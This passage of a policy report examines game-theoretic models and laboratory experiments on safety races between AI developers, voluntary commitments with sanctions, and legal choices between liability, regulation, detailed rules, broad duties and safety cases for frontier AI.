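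In a long race, where the final prize is very far off, teams care more about their income from each round, and a careful team can protect itself by copying an unsafe rival's behaviour in the next round. With the values Han and colleagues use most (a market worth 4 per round, precautions that cost 1) and no monitoring, teams that retaliate like this beat unsafe ones once p is above 0.25. But until p reaches 0.5, the teams would earn more if they were all unsafe. Han and colleagues conclude that governments should encourage risk-taking in such a case. This advice holds only if nobody outside the race gets hurt.

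### Voluntary commitments with sanctions

A regulator that knew the risk could punish unsafe work in the dilemma zone and leave it alone elsewhere. But regulators usually don't know the risk early in a technology's life, which is the Collingridge dilemma again. If they punish all unsafe work, they may also stop developers from taking worthwhile risks. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) proposed a way around this in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*.

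Before the race, each team can offer to commit to safety, and the commitment takes effect if both teams agree. A team that commits and then works unsafely suffers a sanction that slows it down. The other team or an outside institution, such as the European Union, may impose the sanction. A team that refuses to commit can take risks without punishment.

In much of the dilemma zone, the teams that do best are careful with partners who commit, punish those who cheat, and work unsafely against those who refuse. At p = 0.5, two of these teams earn 50 each, while a team that refuses to commit earns only 37.5 against them because they stop being careful too. At p = 0.2, two teams that refuse earn 60 each and two that commit earn 50, so refusal spreads. When the risk is very high, teams are careful without any agreement. The scheme therefore produces roughly the behaviour that suits the teams at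 each level of risk, without a regulator having to measure that risk.

These agreements work only with a sanction, because at p = 0.5 a team that commits and then cheats an honest partner earns 75 and leaves the partner with nothing. In the simulations, an effective sanction cut the cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, while the team that imposed it slowed only from 1 to 0.7. When the punisher lost as much speed as the cheat, some cheats could survive.

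A large enough fine could replace the loss of speed. The cheat earns 25 more than it would by keeping its word, so the fine it expects to pay must be higher than 25. If inspectors catch only half of the cheats, the fine itself must be higher than 50. Someone also has to inspect the companies to catch any cheats.

The result therefore offers little support for the pledges that AI companies have made to the White House, which carry no legal penalty. It better supports contracts, or an industry body that companies join voluntarily but whose rules then bind them. Companies would still need a reason to join. In the model, teams commit because those that have committed stop being careful when they race against a team that refuses. A safety-minded developer might not want to make that threat, let alone carry it out.

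### People outside the race

Han and colleagues also checked what happens when one team's disaster hurts its rival. In a short race the zones stay the same, because a careful team facing an unsafe one has already lost almost everything. They do not count losses to people outside the race.

Suppose that each disaster also does 100 of harm to outsiders, on the same scale as the prize. Two unsafe teams still expect 75 × (1 − p) each, but society also loses an expected 100 × p for each team. Unsafe work is now worse for society than safe work once p is above 0.14, down from 0.33. If each disaster does 1,000 of harm to outsiders, the limit falls to about 0.02. The upper limit stays at 0.78, because the teams don't bear this harm and behave exactly as before. The dilemma zone therefore replaces almost all of the zone where risk-taking looks good.

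This also weakens the case for voluntary commitments. If p = 0.2 and the cost to outsiders is 100, an unsafe team earns 60 but does 20 worth of expected damage to other people. The net gain is 40, less than the 50 from safe work. But the teams keep the full 60, so they refuse to commit, which a voluntary scheme allows. Outsiders would need a rule that binds companies whether or not they sign, or some way to make the companies pay for the damage.

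Outsiders can also benefit from speed, such as when a faster race brings a new medicine sooner. A full account would include these gains, which would move the limit back up if they were large enough. The original model ignores both the gains and the harms to outsiders, which would be hard to justify when the possible harms include a catastrophe.

The result also depends on how Han and colleagues measure the prize. They measure it per round, so finishing early is valuable in itself. If the teams cared only about the size of the prize, two unsafe teams would do worse than two careful ones at any level of risk, and the zone where risk-taking is good for them would disappear.

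The second assumption makes careful companies look weaker than they may be. In the model, a careful team gets nothing against an unsafe rival, even when the rival has a disaster. If the careful team instead finished the race and took the prize after the rival's disaster, its expected payoff against an unsafe rival at p = 0.5 would rise to 50, and the top of the dilemma zone would fall from 0.78 to 0.54. A developer in this position has a good commercial reason to be careful, but only if the accident ruins the company responsible and leaves the market intact. A serious accident might instead turn the public against every AI company or leave little of the market.

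### One careful company or a common rule

A developer that worries about this could slow down on its own. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much that would achieve. Its model has three developers and covers the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer decides how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. It gets the full benefit of moving faster but bears only part of the extra danger.

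When the three developers race, they get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that gives them the best joint result, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 4.1%. If only one developer adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only partly, and the industry gets only part of the benefit.

The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project and are illustrations, not predictions. Gan also tries a starting risk of 25%, and the developers still race faster than they would under the common rule. Like Han and colleagues, Gan leaves out losses to people other than the developers, so the developers would gain from the slower pace even if they cared only about themselves.

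Devoting more computing power to safety without slowing down helps much less in this model. If every developer raises the share of its computing power that goes to safety research from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe falls only to 53.6%. The effect is small largely because Gan assumes that half of normal safety progress comes with time and needs no dedicated computing power, and that the other half has diminishing returns. Five times the computing power therefore produces safety knowledge only about 1.6 times as fast. If safety researchers could make better use of the extra computing power, a rule about safety spending would look better compared with a rule about speed.

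Gan applies the model to the September 2026 accord with the White House, which provides for audits but doesn't limit speed. Audits might lead a developer to put more effort into safety, but the developer would still gain just as much by moving faster.

### What is known about real incentives

The models apply to the real industry only if precautions slow developers down and slower developers lose business. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, reviewed the evidence with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations. They conclude that companies that invest heavily in reducing risk may be at a disadvantage against companies that put speed first. A developer that delays a release for more testing, for example, risks losing market share to a less cautious one. They see a similar problem between countries, since a government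 may hesitate to slow its own industry if it thinks others won't do the same.

They also agree with Askell and colleagues that companies have less reason to prevent harm that is spread over many people, appears late or is hard to trace. It is still unclear how well existing liability law can handle such cases. Several companies may share responsibility for one system, and outsiders often can't see how each managed the risk.

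But developers haven't abandoned precautions, contrary to what the simplest race models would suggest. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new AI models because tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks that year, mostly without a legal duty to do so. Reputation, fear of regulation and the views of staff may all have contributed, and race models leave out most of these factors. Bengio and colleagues found little evidence about how well such voluntary measures work over the long term.

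To study how competition affects safety spending, researchers can put people in a simulated race and vary the risk they face, as in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026). They cannot run the AI industry itself with and without competition and compare the spending.

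## Laboratory experiments on races, pledges and sanctions

The Anh Han, who worked on several of the race models, and Elias Fernández Domingos ran a simulated race for *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and paired them up to play companies racing each other to develop a technology.

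In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe, then saw each other's choice. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also paid more immediately. Two Unsafe players earned 2 units each and two Safe players earned 1 each. If their choices differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 units and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and after each later round. The player who had gone further won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

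The winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. A winner who had always chosen Unsafe faced the maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. A winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time faced half that risk, and the loser faced none. The table gives average earnings for players who never change their approach.

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Always Unsafe against always Safe |
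|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 each | 61.2 each | 109.4 for the Unsafe player, 5.4 for the Safe one |
| 60% | 59 each | 27.2 each | 48.6 for the Unsafe player, 5.4 for the Safe one |
| 90% | 59 each | 6.8 each | 12.2 for the Unsafe player, 5.4 for the Safe one |

When the maximum risk was 60% or 90%, two players who always chose Unsafe did far worse than two who always chose Safe. But a single Unsafe choice was enough to beat a rival who always chose Safe. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, that one choice carried a 10% risk of a setback and raised average earnings from 59 to about 99. The players' main temptation was therefore to choose Unsafe occasionally.

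### What made players choose Unsafe

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han publicly registered their main predictions. They expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and people's general attitude to risk to affect their choices. The data supported neither. From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 55.8% of the time at 60% risk and 56.4% at 90%. The researchers measured attitudes to risk by asking everyone to pick one of six gambles, from a certain 28 units to a coin toss between 2 and 70. People who picked the riskier gambles were no more likely to play Unsafe.

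The researchers added the 10% version after the first results surprised them. Players in it chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time, which suggests that some people respond to a large change in risk. But the researchers ran the versions at different times and recruited rather different groups of people. South Africans made up 69% of the analysed players in the 10% version and 23% in the 60% version. In an analysis that adjusted for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the differences between versions were no longer statistically significant.

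Fernández Domingos and Han found no support for their predictions, so they looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people. They estimated how a player's choice depended on the rival's previous move and on who was ahead. The table below shows changes in the log odds of an Unsafe choice, so a positive number means more Unsafe play. A value of 0.863 multiplies the odds by about 2.4. A player with a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe after the rival played Safe would have a 70% chance after the rival played Unsafe.

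| Statistical model | Effect of an Unsafe move by the rival | Effect of each step the player is ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Separate effects | 0.863 | 0.106 |
| Separate effects, adjusted for the player's first choice | 0.832 | 0.065 |
| Effects that depend on each other | 0.640 | −0.238 |
| Effects that depend on each other, adjusted for the player's first choice | 0.607 | −0.296 |
| Effects that depend on each other, with a separate baseline for each pair | 0.282 | −0.286 |

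The evidence that falling behind leads to unsafe play is weak, despite the paper's title. In the two simplest models, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often. Only one of the five estimates (−0.296) is significant at the 5% level, and barely. The three negative estimates, which link being behind to more Unsafe play, apply only to rounds after both players had chosen Safe. After a player's own Unsafe move, the same models imply that being ahead went with slightly more Unsafe play.

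The effect of the rival's behaviour is better supported. It is positive in all five models and clearly significant in the first four. The fifth model, the kind of analysis the researchers had preregistered, accounts for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout. In that model, the effect shrinks by more than half and narrowly misses significance, so some of the apparent imitation may come from differences between pairs. The researchers also caution that these are associations, because each player's moves depend on everything both players have done before.

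The experiment also had no version without a rival, so nobody can tell how much of the unsafe play was due to competition. If players do copy each other, though, one careless developer could make the others less careful, and a promise that rivals believed would improve safety beyond the company that made it.

The results also give reason for caution about the formal models. Fernández Domingos and Han built a version of their race model for this game. When simulated players strongly favoured whatever earned most, Unsafe play almost vanished at 90% risk, whereas real players still chose it more than half the time. The model matched real players only after the researchers made earnings matter much less and added more random behaviour.

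### Promises and fines in shared-resource games

Players in the simulated race couldn't make promises or punish each other, and no regulator inspected them. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest testing commitments, monitoring and liability next. Economists and political scientists have long studied promises and punishment in experiments on shared resources, such as fisheries and pastures. Each user gains by taking more, but if everyone does so, the resource is depleted and all of them end up poorer. Developers deciding how much to test face the same kind of collective action problem.

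Many political theorists held that people can't be trusted to keep such agreements unless an outside authority enforces them. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, tested this by giving groups a chance to make promises (covenants), to punish each other (swords), or both. Ostrom described the design and results of this line of research in a lecture, *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (1998).

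In each round, the eight members of a group divided their tokens between a safe investment, which paid a fixed five cents per token, and a shared resource, which paid less per token as the group put more in. With 10 tokens each and no chance to talk, groups earned 37% of the maximum possible. With 25 tokens each they could do much more damage to the resource, and they earned −3%.

The researchers then let some groups meet face to face before every round. Members still made their decisions in private, and afterwards they learned only the group's total. With 10 tokens each, they earned close to the maximum and broke their agreements on 19 of 368 occasions. If the total was too high, members scolded the unknown culprit, and a remark such as "some scumbucket is investing more than we agreed upon" was often enough to restore compliance. With 25 tokens, when cheating was more profitable, promises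 were less effective.

In other groups, members could see what each person had invested and pay a fee of 5 to 20 cents to fine somebody 10 to 80 cents. They often did so, although a purely selfish player would never pay to punish somebody for the group's benefit. Some greedy members who were fined then took revenge on people they suspected of fining them. The table compares the results for groups with 25 tokens per person.

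| What the group could do | Share of maximum earnings | Broken agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine | −3% | No agreement |
| Talk before every round | 62% | 13% |
| Fine each other without talking | 39%, but the cost of the fines wiped out the gain | No agreement |
| Talk once, then fine each other | 85%, or 69% after the cost of the fines | Not given |
| Agree on a plan and choose their own fines | 93% | 4% |

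The last row comes from experienced players whom the researchers invited back to decide whether they wanted fines. Four of the six groups adopted a plan with fines. The other two earned 56% of the maximum, and Ostrom reports a 42% defection rate for them. The groups with fines produced the best result for self-governance in the series, but there were only four of them, and they chose the arrangement themselves, so they may have been people who would have cooperated well without fines.

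Later research gives clearer support for communication than for fines. *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance* used a more realistic shared resource, with nonlinear costs and benefits. Letting people punish each other didn't increase cooperation, with or without communication, while informal agreements worked well. Most experiments make communication free, however. Janssen, Tyson and Lee point out in *The effect of constrained communication and limited information* that it has a cost in real disputes over resources.

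These results show that a pledge can change behaviour without a legal penalty, contrary to the simplest argument against pledges. They also show that pledges depend heavily on information. Ostrom's groups knew the rules exactly, could work out the best plan, and learned after every round whether somebody had cheated. AI developers, by contrast, disagree about how much testing is enough, and they can't check each month whether the industry's total testing falls short.

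### Deposits and the option to stay out

Everyone in Ostrom's groups had to take part, whereas a company can decline to sign a pledge. Experiments on environmental agreements are a closer comparison, because countries can also decline to join.

Cherry and McEvoy (2013), in *Enforcing Compliance with Environmental Agreements in the Absence of Strong Institutions*, studied a deposit scheme. Each participant decides whether to join an agreement to contribute to something that benefits the whole group, and those who join pay a deposit. If enough people join, the members choose how much to contribute, and those who keep to the agreement get their deposits back. A large enough deposit would deter cheating just as a fine would, and a company can't avoid losing it by going bankrupt.

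In a follow-up, *Refundable Deposits as Enforcement Mechanisms in Cooperative Agreements* (2017), Cherry and McEvoy found that deposits could increase contributions without a strong regulator. Deposits worked even when they were too small to make cheating unprofitable, and when participants were unsure how much good their contributions would do. They suggest that deposits help people coordinate. The finding about uncertainty is encouraging for AI, where nobody knows exactly how much harm a precaution will prevent. Still, somebody would have to hold the developers' deposits and judge whether each had kept its pledge, which requires access to their test records.

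Paying for enforcement can discourage members. McEvoy (2008) reports an experiment in which members of a voluntary agreement could break their commitments and had to pay for enforcement. Contributions fell, partly because many members cheated and partly because an agreement now needed more members to be worthwhile. Contributions rose significantly when the agreement took effect only if everyone joined. Under Hassabis's proposal for an industry body, developers would also pay for their own supervision. The cost of inspectors would be small next to a leading developer's revenue, but the number of members would matter just as much.

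The study most directly relevant to voluntary AI commitments is *When Does Informal Enforcement Work?*, published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*. Participants could avoid contributing either by staying out of an agreement or by joining and then cheating. Punishing cheats improved compliance significantly when participation was also enforced, but did not improve it otherwise.

In Han and colleagues' model, teams enforced participation by racing unsafely against any team that refused to commit. A government could enforce it less dangerously, for example by buying AI systems only from companies that join an industry body and submit to inspection. Without some such measure, a body with strict penalties could end up policing only the companies willing to accept them.

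### From paid volunteers to AI companies

Players in the simulated race received £2 for taking part and could earn at most another £5. Behaviour may change when billions are at stake, and the shared-resource experiments suggest that cooperation may weaken. Groups that could talk earned nearly 100% of the maximum when each person had 10 tokens, but only 62% when each had 25 and so had more to gain from cheating. Promises between AI developers may be weaker still, but no one can calculate how much weaker from experiments with stakes measured in cents.

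Companies also make decisions differently from individuals. A person who breaks a promise to seven people in the same room may feel ashamed, while a chief executive can blame competition or the shareholders. But a chief executive also has to worry about employees, regulators and the company's reputation, none of which were in the simulated race. Some experimenters on shared resources have partly dealt with this problem by recruiting people who make their living from such resources instead of university students (Mestelman 2014, *Appropriate from a Common Pool Resource*). Researchers could similarly recruit people who decide on safety testing at AI companies.

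None of these games harmed anyone outside the group. In the simulated race a setback hurt only the winner, and in the resource games overuse hurt only the people who shared the resource. It was therefore fair to measure the success of Ostrom's best groups by their own earnings. AI developers that became equally good at making and enforcing agreements could also use that skill to agree on less testing than the public would want.

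## High-level duties or detailed rules: the theory of the choice

Developers that keep their agreements with each other may still neglect people outside the industry. The law can change that by making developers liable for harm after it happens or by requiring precautions in advance. A legislature that requires precautions must choose between a broad duty and detailed rules. Economists and legal scholars worked on both choices long before frontier AI existed. Their theories help identify which facts matter, but someone still has to find out what those facts are for AI.

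### Liability after harm or precautions in advance

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, compared liability with safety regulation in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984). He named four considerations: whether companies or officials know more about the risk, whether a company could pay in full for the harm it did, whether it might avoid being sued, and what each method costs to administer. He thought existing law broadly followed them. Courts handle typical accidents mainly through liability, while governments directly regulate serious hazards to health and the environment.

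Liability leaves the choice of precautions to the company, which is an advantage if the company understands its own risks best. A frontier developer usually does, because its staff can test an unreleased model without restriction and see how it was trained. But officials sometimes know things that companies don't, and in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) this strengthens the case for regulation. A company that underestimates a danger will take too little care even if it expects to pay for all the harm. AI companies may underestimate the danger of theft by foreign spies, for example. Schuett and colleagues point out that national security experts have experience of attacks by states, some of it classified, that many people in the industry lack.

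Shavell's model also shows how a company's ability to pay affects the care it takes. The company spends x on precautions, which reduces the probability p(x) of an accident that would do harm h. Society is best off when x + p(x) × h is as low as possible. But a company with assets y can't pay more than y, and victims sue only with probability q. The company therefore minimises x + p(x) × q × (h or y, whichever is smaller).

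Suppose that spending x million dollars reduces the chance of an accident to 1/(1 + x), and that an accident would do $10 billion of harm. The best amount to spend is $99 million, which leaves a 1% chance of an accident. A company with only $400 million to lose would spend $19 million and accept a 5% chance. If victims sued only a quarter of the time, the same company would spend $9 million and accept a 10% chance.

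Leading developers are worth far more than $400 million and could pay for most ordinary accidents. However, Shavell notes that even a large firm can often do more harm than it could pay for, as a developer would if its model helped to start a pandemic. Requiring developers to buy insurance would increase the money available to victims, but it could also make developers less careful unless insurers were able to check their precautions and charge careless companies more.

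Shavell thought companies were most likely to escape being sued when harm is hard to trace or widely spread. Harm from AI can be either. If a criminal uses a model to write malware, the victims may never learn which one. Even if they find out, the developer can argue that the criminal would have got the same help elsewhere.

Liability is generally cheaper to administer than regulation. Under a negligence rule, a court examines a company's conduct only after somebody has been hurt, and the company pays only if it was careless. Shavell (2012) points out in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* that regulators ordinarily check companies whether or not any harm has occurred. The saving from liability is large when thousands of businesses each have a small chance of an accident. But there are only a handful of frontier developers, so a government could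 inspect all of them for a sum that is tiny compared with the harm a catastrophe would do.

The four tests don't all favour the same method, and in Shavell's model it is often best to use both. A regulator that can't tell risky companies from safer ones has to set the same requirement for all of them. In the invented example, suppose one developer could do $400 million of harm and another $19.6 billion. The ideal spending is $19 million for the safer developer and $139 million for the riskier one. A regulator that knows only the average would require each to spend $99 million, which is too much for the safer developer and too little for the riskier one.

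Liability can correct some of this. If each developer has assets of $14.4 billion and victims always sue, the threat of lawsuits makes the riskier developer spend $119 million whatever the regulator requires. The regulator can then reduce its requirement to $19 million, the right amount for the safer developer. But if each has assets of only $400 million, lawsuits never make either spend more than $19 million, and the regulator should go on requiring $99 million. For frontier AI, this suggests leaving ordinary harms largely to the courts and requiring precautions against catastrophes in advance.

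Courts also make mistakes. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue that unpredictable verdicts discourage companies from starting useful activities. They suggest that a government could set safety requirements in advance and reduce the penalties for companies that meet them, or in some situations protect those companies from liability altogether. California's SB 813 would give developers this kind of protection. But unlike reduced penalties, full protection would leave a developer with no legal reason to do more than the minimum, even if its models are unusually dangerous.

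### The cost of writing a law and the cost of applying it

A requirement to take precautions can be a high-level duty or a detailed rule. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) analysed this choice in terms of cost. He uses "standard" to mean a high-level duty, not a technical standard from a standards body. In his analysis, a duty and a rule differ in when someone works out what the law requires. Lawmakers do this in advance for a rule, such as a speed limit of 70 miles per hour. Under a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, a court decides what was reasonable after someone has driven.

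Detailed rules usually cost more to write than high-level duties, because lawmakers have to investigate the subject first. Duties usually cost more to apply, because each company has to work out what the duty requires for its own plans, and a court or regulator then has to decide again what it required, given what the company did.

Suppose a detailed rule costs 10 to write and 0.5 each time somebody applies it, while a high-level duty costs 1 to write and 2 each time. After n uses, the rule has cost 10 + 0.5n and the duty 1 + 2n. Both total 13 after six uses, and the rule is cheaper from the seventh use onward.

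This assumes that the rule stays useful. If the technology changes so fast that lawmakers have to rewrite the rule every year, they pay the 10 again each time. The table gives total costs over five years, assuming that the duty never needs rewriting.

| Uses per year | Rule written once | Rule rewritten every year | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 55 | 21 |
| 5 | 22.5 | 62.5 | 51 |
| 10 | 35 | 75 | 101 |

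With five uses a year, a lasting rule is much cheaper than the duty, but a rule that must be rewritten every year costs more than the duty. Over five years, the rewritten rule is cheaper only with at least seven uses a year. Five developers that each released two major models a year would produce ten uses, if each release counted as one. Having few frontier developers therefore does not by itself make a duty cheaper, even when the technology changes quickly. Which option is cheaper also depends on how often they release models and on the real costs, which nobody has measured.

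A duty can also become cheaper with use if the regulator publishes its decisions, because developers can see what it has accepted before. Suppose the first three decisions cost 2 each and later uses cost only 0.5. Fifty uses then cost 30.5, less than the 35 for a rule written once. But decisions about old models may not help much with new ones, just as rules go out of date.

These sums leave out the harm from bad requirements. A rule written for last year's dangers could cost little to apply and still fail to prevent an accident. The sums also leave out how well companies comply. Kaplow expects people to follow the law more closely when they can learn cheaply what it requires, which favours rules. This advantage matters less for a frontier developer than for a small business, because the developer can afford lawyers and engineers to study a broad duty.

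The small number of developers creates another problem for duties. A regulator deciding what counts as adequate testing will probably look at what the leading companies do. Each company is large enough to influence that benchmark, so one that expects to be judged by it has a reason to test less now. Companies can't weaken a rule this way once lawmakers have written it, although they can lobby while it is being drafted.

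Kaplow also separates the choice between rules and duties from the choice between simple and complex law. The computing thresholds in AI laws are simple rules that cover large harmless models and miss small dangerous ones. A more complex rule could also use test results and the number of users, and would misclassify fewer models. When a careful official applies a duty to every detail of a case, it is therefore fairer to compare that duty with a rule that covers the same details, which would take more work to write, than with a crude rule.

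### Requiring a company to plan

Management-based regulation requires a company to write its own detailed rules. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, divide a company's work into planning, acting and output, and distinguish types of regulation by the stage they apply to. A government can prescribe equipment or steps at the acting stage, or limit outputs such as pollution. Management-based regulation applies to the planning stage, so the company must study its own hazards, decide how to control them and write procedures for its staff.

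Their clearest example is food safety. Inspectors in American meat plants traditionally checked carcasses by sight and smell, which doesn't reveal most bacteria. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture began to require a system called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points. Under this system, a company lists what could go wrong at every stage after food enters the plant. It identifies the points where it can remove or reduce each hazard, such as cooking, and sets a limit for each, such as a minimum temperature. It must also say how staff will check the limit, what they will do if a batch fails, and how the company will find and remove the cause. The regulations give examples of hazards and responses but don't prescribe any particular action.

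American regulators took a similar approach to chemical plants after a 1984 accident in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people. Under a 1992 regulation, firms that hold more than a set quantity of certain dangerous chemicals must analyse what could go wrong and act on the results. A simple numerical rule determines which firms must make a plan, but each firm decides most of its plan's contents. An AI law that used a computing threshold to decide which developers must write a safety framework would work similarly.

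Coglianese and Lazer see several advantages in letting companies write their own safety rules. The people who know most about the hazards choose the precautions and can try out better ones. Managers and staff may also be more willing to follow rules that their own company wrote. Coglianese and Lazer argue that the approach works best when companies differ a lot and officials have trouble measuring results. Both conditions hold fairly well for frontier AI. The best way to test a model varies from one model to the next, and a year without a catastrophe is weak evidence that a developer was careful, because it may just have been lucky.

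The main difficulty is deciding what counts as good management. A company could produce a plan that covers every required heading but leaves out a serious danger. The meat regulations deal with this partly by also holding companies responsible for the result. A plant doesn't need advance approval for its plan, but inspectors can read its records and take their own samples. A company that ships contaminated food breaks the law even if it followed its plan. An AI law could likewise combine a duty to plan with a duty not to release a dangerous model, so that a company would be liable for releasing one even if its plan had missed the danger.

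Planning requirements have had mixed results. In *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, Coglianese and Nash (2005) warned against making them the mainstay of environmental protection.

### Choosing the wording one precaution at a time

Schuett and colleagues applied this older work to frontier AI in 2024. They treat duties and rules as two ends of a spectrum and argue that lawmakers should choose a point on it separately for each requirement, so a single law could be very detailed about one precaution and very broad about another. The right level of detail can also change over time, increasing as people learn which precautions work or decreasing if detailed rules turn out to be burdensome and ineffective.

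Their method has two sets of questions. The first set determines how specific a requirement should be at most:

- How well do people understand the risk?
- Is it clear what a company should do to reduce it?
- How important is it that companies know exactly what the law requires?
- How closely do the companies' interests match the aim of the law?

A specific rule may prescribe the wrong thing when experts disagree about the danger or the remedy. Lawmakers have more reason to be specific if companies need certainty or would exploit any freedom the law left them.

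The second set of questions is about whether the legislature, a regulator or a standards body should write the details. Lawmakers should consider how much each of these knows, how quickly it can update a requirement, whether its interests match the law's aim, and whether a higher authority can correct its work. For example, a standards body run largely by the industry might have the most expertise but might also choose requirements that are cheap to meet. A regulator can limit this danger by keeping the power to decide whether following a technical standard counts as obeying the law.

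Schuett and colleagues tried the method on nine safety practices the British government listed in 2023. They stress that the method is coarse and that they are unsure exactly where many of the practices belong.

| Practice | How specific for now | Main reason | Who should fill in the details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks | Broad | Experts disagree about which dangers need which precautions | Developers, with regulators reviewing their work |
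| Testing for dangerous capabilities | Broad | Methods are new, and the best ones differ between models | Mainly developers |
| Reporting to governments and others | Quite specific | It is fairly clear what to ask for, and companies may want to withhold it | Regulators |
| Security against theft | In between | Good security depends on technical details, but governments have relevant experience | Regulators and standards bodies, with national security experts |
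| Ways for outsiders to report flaws | Specific for ordinary software flaws, broader for flaws in the model | The software industry has established methods, but flaws in a model may have no known fix | Regulators for software, standards bodies and developers for models |
| Labels and hidden marks on AI-made material | Fairly specific, but broader for new uses such as AI agents | Other fields have standards to adapt | Standards bodies, with help from developers |
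| Research on AI risks | Broad | People disagree about which research matters most | Developers, academics and civil society, within areas that governments could outline |
| Preventing misuse | Broad | The most effective methods keep changing | Developers, with standards bodies setting targets |
| Checking training data | Broad | Nobody fully understands which data create risks | Mainly developers |

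Comparing reporting with misuse prevention shows how the method works. A regulator that wants information about a model can already list most of what it needs, such as test results, safeguards and serious incidents, and collecting information is routine work for regulators. Developers may prefer vague answers to protect trade secrets, so a detailed list of questions is better than a request for "relevant information".

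To prevent misuse, developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, filter its inputs and outputs, or watch accounts for suspicious activity. In 2024 most work on refusals relied on training with human feedback, but new research suggested that changing how a model represents harmful behaviour internally might be more effective. A law requiring the older method would have made developers spend money on it even if the newer one worked better. Schuett and colleagues therefore want standards bodies to set a target, such as a level of resistance to prompts designed to get round the safeguards, and let developers choose how to reach it.

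Developers' interests can conflict with the public's over both misuse and reporting. Detailed rules suit reporting better than misuse prevention mainly because people know much more about what a good report contains than about how to stop misuse. A detailed reporting rule also makes a broad duty to prevent misuse easier to enforce, because the regulator can see what each developer did and how well it worked.

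Testing for dangerous capabilities is the hardest case. In a survey of 51 specialists that Schuett and colleagues cite, 98% agreed that developers should run such tests, and the same share agreed that they should have outsiders attack their models before release. But there is no agreed way to do the tests. The results depend heavily on elicitation, which means getting a model to show everything it can do by giving it better prompts, software tools or extra training. A tester who does this badly will miss abilities that users later discover. The company that built a model generally knows best how to elicit its abilities, so Schuett and colleagues would keep even technical standards on testing fairly broad.

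### Broad duties first, and the assumptions behind them

Schuett and colleagues recommend that lawmakers begin with mostly broad duties, such as a requirement to reduce the risks of frontier AI to an acceptable level. They would write detailed rules from the start only for precautions that people already understand, such as reporting. Their advice has two conditions. Regulators and independent experts must closely monitor how developers comply, with powers to demand information and correct bad practice, and perhaps with officials based permanently in developers' offices. Governments must also hire people who can judge the results. As these people learn which precautions work, the law should become more detailed.

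The recommendation depends on seven assumptions:

1. People understand the risks of frontier AI poorly, and the risks change quickly. Regulators therefore need room to adapt.
2. Many safety practices are new. If lawmakers prescribe them too early, they may restrict useful work without making AI safe enough.
3. Developers are best placed to invent better precautions. They employ many of the leading safety researchers and can give them full access to the models. A duty lets a company benefit from finding a cheaper or better method, whereas a rule can force it to keep using the old one.
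4. Developers' interests don't match the public's, so somebody has to supervise them.
5. Regulators have limited expertise and information, so developers should do the work of finding suitable precautions.
6. Regulators are better at judging a company's precautions than at writing detailed rules for them.
7. Frontier developers can cope with uncertainty about what the law requires, because they are few and rich.

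Schuett and colleagues accept that a more detailed approach might be better if any of these assumptions is wrong. Lawmakers could then list permitted training methods, ban models with particular abilities, or limit the computing power a developer may use.

Some of the assumptions are weaker than they were in 2024, because Britain's AI Security Institute has tested advanced models and more developers have published safety frameworks. Lawmakers now have more examples to draw on, which gives them a reason to make some requirements more specific, as Schuett and colleagues expected them to. But a widely used precaution may still not work, and a legislature that copied common practice might make every developer carry out the same ineffective test.

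Conflicting interests don't clearly favour either rules or duties, as Schuett and colleagues admit. A company that wants to do as little as possible can interpret a duty to suit itself or look for gaps in a rule, so there is a good case for supervision under either. Developers' lead in safety research also depends partly on law and policy. University researchers would be better able to invent precautions if developers had to give them access to advanced models, and Schuett and colleagues think lawmakers could already write fairly specific rules about such access.

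The most important assumption is that regulators can judge precautions more easily than they can prescribe them, and it is only partly convincing. An official who couldn't have designed a good security system may still notice that hundreds of employees can copy the model. It is harder to notice what a developer failed to discover, because if the company's testers missed a dangerous ability, it won't be in the report the official reads. The official would need somebody at least as good as the testers at drawing out a model's abilities, and Schuett and colleagues themselves say that the people best at this are employed by the developers.

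Regulators have one advantage over a developer's own staff in that they can compare companies. If four developers test whether their models can help make a virus more infectious and a fifth doesn't, an official can ask the fifth to explain. Schuett and colleagues also suggest asking independent specialists where officials lack the knowledge. This works if enough specialists are free of ties to the companies they would judge.

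### Making a developer argue that its model is safe

A regulator enforcing a broad duty needs something definite to judge. It can ask for a safety case, in which the developer argues that a model is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes how this could work. The developer writes the case before a major decision, such as a release. An independent reviewer examines it, assuming the model is unsafe until the developer gives convincing reasons to think otherwise. The people responsible for the decision, who may be the company's board or a regulator, then use the case to decide.

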